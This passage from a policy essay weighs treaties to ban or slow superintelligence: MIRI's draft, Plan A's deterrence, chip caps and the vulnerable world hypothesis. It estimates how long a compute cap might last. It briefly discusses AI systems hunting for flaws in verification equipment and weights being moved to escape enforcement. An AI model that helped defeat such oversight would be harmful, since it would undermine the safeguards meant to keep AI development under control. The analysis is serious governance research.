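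Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence community would probably notice a large secret effort. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason to doubt this, because its scale stayed hidden until a scientist defected, 14 years after the treaty against such weapons took effect. The case supports their emphasis on whistleblowers, but it also shows that a secret programme can run for years before one comes forward.

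Scher considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem. A secret project now needs both chips and rare human expertise, so either might expose it. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, chips and a capable model will be enough. Copies of an AI system would be much harder to find than people, though governments could monitor known copies more intrusively than they could monitor people. AI may already be doing much of the research by the time any treaty takes effect.

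Scher guesses that a ban would reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because investors would withdraw, most companies would obey, and researchers would risk prison. He calls the figure speculative and says that it depends on credible enforcement. The paper also does not specify which research a treaty would forbid, so the estimate cannot be tested against a specific rule.

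### Slowing down in the open

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published a different plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this course "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers believe that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to prepare. They therefore accept much of the inevitability argument, but not the conclusion that restrictions are pointless.

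Plan A would delay superintelligence but would not prevent AGI. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which accompanies an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario. AI systems must by then be doing most of the work people used to do.

The plan also treats research differently from MIRI's draft. It would slow algorithmic progress, but it relies on an agreement, described in *Total research transparency would be nice*, that each side will let the other see all its AI research. This openness would help outsiders judge whether a new system was safe, but it would also make a dangerous method easier for others to copy.

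Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued at length about this trade-off. One critic wanted to confine advanced AI research to people with security clearances and punish anyone who shared results, arguing that open publication had driven most scientific progress. A member of the project replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, but was open to a stricter version if governments would support it. Another commenter pointed out that secrecy would not solve the problem if officials from both countries could see the research, because once they knew of a very efficient algorithm, either government could run it in secret. The agreement would then last only if both governments feared the system too much to use it even when they expected not to be caught.

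To deter cheating, Plan A relies on each side's ability to destroy the other's data centres, which its supporters call mutually assured compute destruction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, the plan aims to have at least 98.5 per cent of AI chips at sites that inspectors can audit. But the number of hidden chips matters more than their share of the total. If the world had ten million AI chips, the remaining 1.5 per cent would be 150,000, enough for a very large training run.

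In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Forethought doubts that this deterrent would work quickly enough. If AI systems could already improve themselves, a country that broke the agreement might make enormous progress in the days it took others to notice. It might also copy the model's weights and its new methods to another site before anyone destroyed the data centre, and it could have millions of expert-level AI systems search for flaws in the verification equipment. Forethought suggests that developers everywhere should build their systems to refuse to search for such flaws, though a government that controlled its own model might be able to remove the safeguard.

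Members of the AI Futures Project give Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and put the risk of catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, suggests deciding less in advance. In *Idea*, MacAskill (2026) proposes that governments agree on a threshold that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Crossing the threshold would trigger an international convention. Countries that verifiably paused AI development could send delegates, who would draft treaties on subjects including restricting AI, sharing new resources and protecting democracy.

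A convention is easier for governments to accept now because it requires little of them until the danger is obvious. But it depends on someone recognising the threshold in time. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability. If a model that could do AI research already existed, a treaty would have to control how people used it as well as what they trained, which would require monitoring far more chips much more closely.

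### Abuse, force and unclear rules

A ban would give governments new powers over computing and research, and some would probably misuse them. Officials could use interviews and employee monitoring to harass political opponents, or reject research for reasons unrelated to AGI. Scher acknowledges these risks and notes that they vary by method. Monitoring software on researchers' computers is much easier to abuse than a reporting line for whistleblowers.

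Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unprecedented power. This is a serious reply to someone who thinks such a system is close and controllable. People who think superintelligence is far away would find little reassurance in it, because they would be accepting surveillance now to get protection from something that might not happen for a century. A narrow mandate and independent courts would reduce the risk of abuse in countries that already have them, but a treaty could not easily create them elsewhere.

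A ban would also have to deal with countries that don't join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Under the draft, members would therefore deny non-members AI chips and the machines for making them. If a non-member still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres.

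Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If every government came to believe this, few would need to be forced to comply. It would be harder to enforce the ban on a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated. Threatening a small country's data centres might work, but bombing those of a nuclear power could start the kind of catastrophe the ban is meant to prevent. For the same reason, the United States and China could not safely use force against each other, so the agreement would probably end if either left.

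Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 Israeli and American attacks on Iranian nuclear sites as a precedent for the use of force. Those attacks show that governments will sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme. They are a less useful guide to AI, because an enrichment plant is easier to identify than a data centre doing forbidden work, and a country can copy weights and algorithms to another site before an attack.

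Article VIII would also be hard to apply, because it restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" and nobody knows which research would. A biologist who found a better way to train a model of proteins might discover that the method also worked for general-purpose systems. The draft creates an office to answer researchers' questions about the rules, and lets the head of that office change them for 30 days without the council's approval. This would help honest researchers, but frequent changes could discourage legal work that came close to what the rules forbid. In the United States, a ban on publication would also have to survive the constitutional objections that officials met when they tried to control cryptography.

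These burdens would be far greater if someone could train AGI on a few home computers, because enforcement would then have to extend to homes.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom considered the extreme version of this problem in his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asked readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Physicists could not have known this was impossible until they studied the atom, and if it had been possible, civilisation might not have survived the discovery.

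Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and they cannot reliably solve serious global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so much that some will do harm even when they suffer greatly for it themselves.

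If anyone could use a black ball, the world would need extremely effective preventive policing, because punishment afterwards would be too late. Bostrom illustrated how far this might go with a device that everyone would have to wear, which would continuously send video and sound to a monitoring centre. He recognised that a government could use such a system for oppression, and he did not claim that the hypothesis was true. He argued that some dangers might be so great that even this system would be better than the alternative.

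An algorithm for training a dangerous AGI on home computers would be close to a black ball. The paper therefore somewhat supports Kurzweil's claim that giving up a broad technology would require a totalitarian system, but only once the technology is cheap. A ban that began while AGI still needed a large data centre could avoid most of the surveillance such a system would involve, for as long as the ban kept anyone from finding cheap methods. This is the best argument for restricting research early, although enforcing those restrictions would also take some surveillance.

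### How long would a cap last?

A calculation shows how the time available depends on research. Suppose that training AGI with today's methods takes 10^27 FLOP, and that someone has eight unmonitored H100s, half the draft agreement's limit. At about 40 per cent of their full speed, these chips deliver 10^23 FLOP in a year, which is one ten-thousandth of the computation needed.

If methods improve by a factor of g each year, the gap closes after

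t = log(10,000) / log(g) years.

Suppose a research ban cuts effort to a fraction e of its earlier level and progress slows in proportion. An improvement that used to take one year then takes 1/e years, so t is multiplied by 1/e. The table uses the two ends of Scher's range for e.

| Yearly improvement before the ban | Research continues freely | Effort falls to 10% | Effort falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
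| 1.5-fold | 23 years | 227 years | 2,270 years |
| 3-fold | 8 years | 84 years | 840 years |
| 6-fold | 5 years | 51 years | 510 years |
| 60-fold | 2 years | 22 years | 225 years |

Without a research ban, a cap on large clusters would last less than a decade unless progress was slow. If research were also banned, the cap could last for most of a century at the middle rates. The 60-fold rate is probably too high for a world in which nobody has built AGI, because it is for matching models that already exist. The 1.5-fold rate may be more accurate for small clusters. In the study by Gundlach and colleagues, someone with a small computer gained less than 100-fold over 11 years, which is at most about 1.5-fold a year.

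The requirement of 10^27 FLOP is a guess. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year at full effort, and research continues at a tenth of that effort, each tenfold increase or decrease in the requirement lengthens or shortens the time the cap would last by about 21 years. If AGI needs only 10^24 FLOP, roughly what a human brain performs in 30 years, the cap would last 21 years instead of 84. If it needs 10^30, the cap would last 147 years. Hidden clusters could also be larger than assumed, and a secret site with 1,000 H100s would reduce the 84 years to about 40.

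Progress may not slow in proportion to the cut in effort. Researchers often duplicate each other's work, and those who remained would probably choose the most promising ideas. If progress depended on the square root of effort, cutting effort to a tenth would reduce its speed only to about a third, and 84 years would become 27. But researchers cut off from one another might each achieve much less than they do now. Nobody has measured how progress depends on effort under a ban.

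The calculation also assumes that hidden chips never get faster. Suppose an unmonitored cluster of the same cost became 1.3 times as powerful each year. In the 3-fold row, with a tenth of the effort, the cap would last about 25 years rather than 84, because most of the improvement would come from hardware. MIRI's draft restricts research on AI chips partly for this reason. But it does not stop the sale of ordinary computers, which might eventually become powerful enough to build AGI.

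The weakest assumption is that people do the research. If hidden AI systems replaced the lost research effort, the 84 years would shrink back to 8, and if they did more than replace it, the time could be shorter still. A ban would therefore have a much better chance of lasting if it began before AI could do research alone.

All of these figures describe how long a cap could work if governments kept enforcing it. Even a small yearly risk that they would stop adds up over 84 years.

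### What the time would be for

The delay in MIRI's draft is mainly meant to allow time for research on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match what people want. The restrictions would last until conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest that this might require years of successful alignment research, broad agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a cautious AI project that the whole world could monitor. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but could also be too short.

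Some people think a short pause would be enough because AI systems could do this research themselves. Scher and colleagues answer that early AGI may be too weak to solve the problem, and that a stronger system would have to be trustworthy before anyone could safely rely on its help. They also say that the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in more advanced systems, which a ban would prevent researchers from studying. Plan A's gradual progress would let researchers test their methods on better systems, but it would also bring superintelligence closer.

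Delay could also change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Better computer security and faster vaccine production would make the world safer from people who misuse AI. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would be enough against superintelligence, because some attacks may take far fewer resources to carry out than to stop.

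The protective technology with the clearest benefit may be equipment for enforcing the ban. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop chips that could report securely on their own use, even if a government tried to tamper with them. They think owners could fit existing chips with similar devices in another one to two years. Inspectors would then need less access to data centres. Developing this equipment in the first few years of a ban, when checking would be most intrusive, could make the ban easier to enforce in the following decades.

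A few people want to use the time to make humans more capable. One commenter on *AI 2040* argued that a more intelligent population would make better decisions about superintelligence and might find ways to delay it further. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that greatly raising everyone's intelligence would almost certainly take more than 30 years, and that some of the enhanced people might build superintelligence faster.

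Governments could also use the time to negotiate a permanent settlement, as MacAskill's convention would try to do. They might decide never to build superintelligence, or to build it together under agreed rules. A permanent ban would be harder to maintain, because enforcement would have to continue after the original leaders had gone and even if the required hardware became cheap. A ban meant to last only until researchers solve the alignment problem would not have to hold for as long, but nobody knows how long that would be.

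Scher and colleagues expect that if a ban began to fail before then, leaders might have to choose between two dangerous options. They could continue the ban and risk a secret project building superintelligence, or end it and build superintelligence themselves. Any progress on alignment by that point would make the second option less dangerous, and could do the same for the first if the people running the secret project knew of the work and used it.
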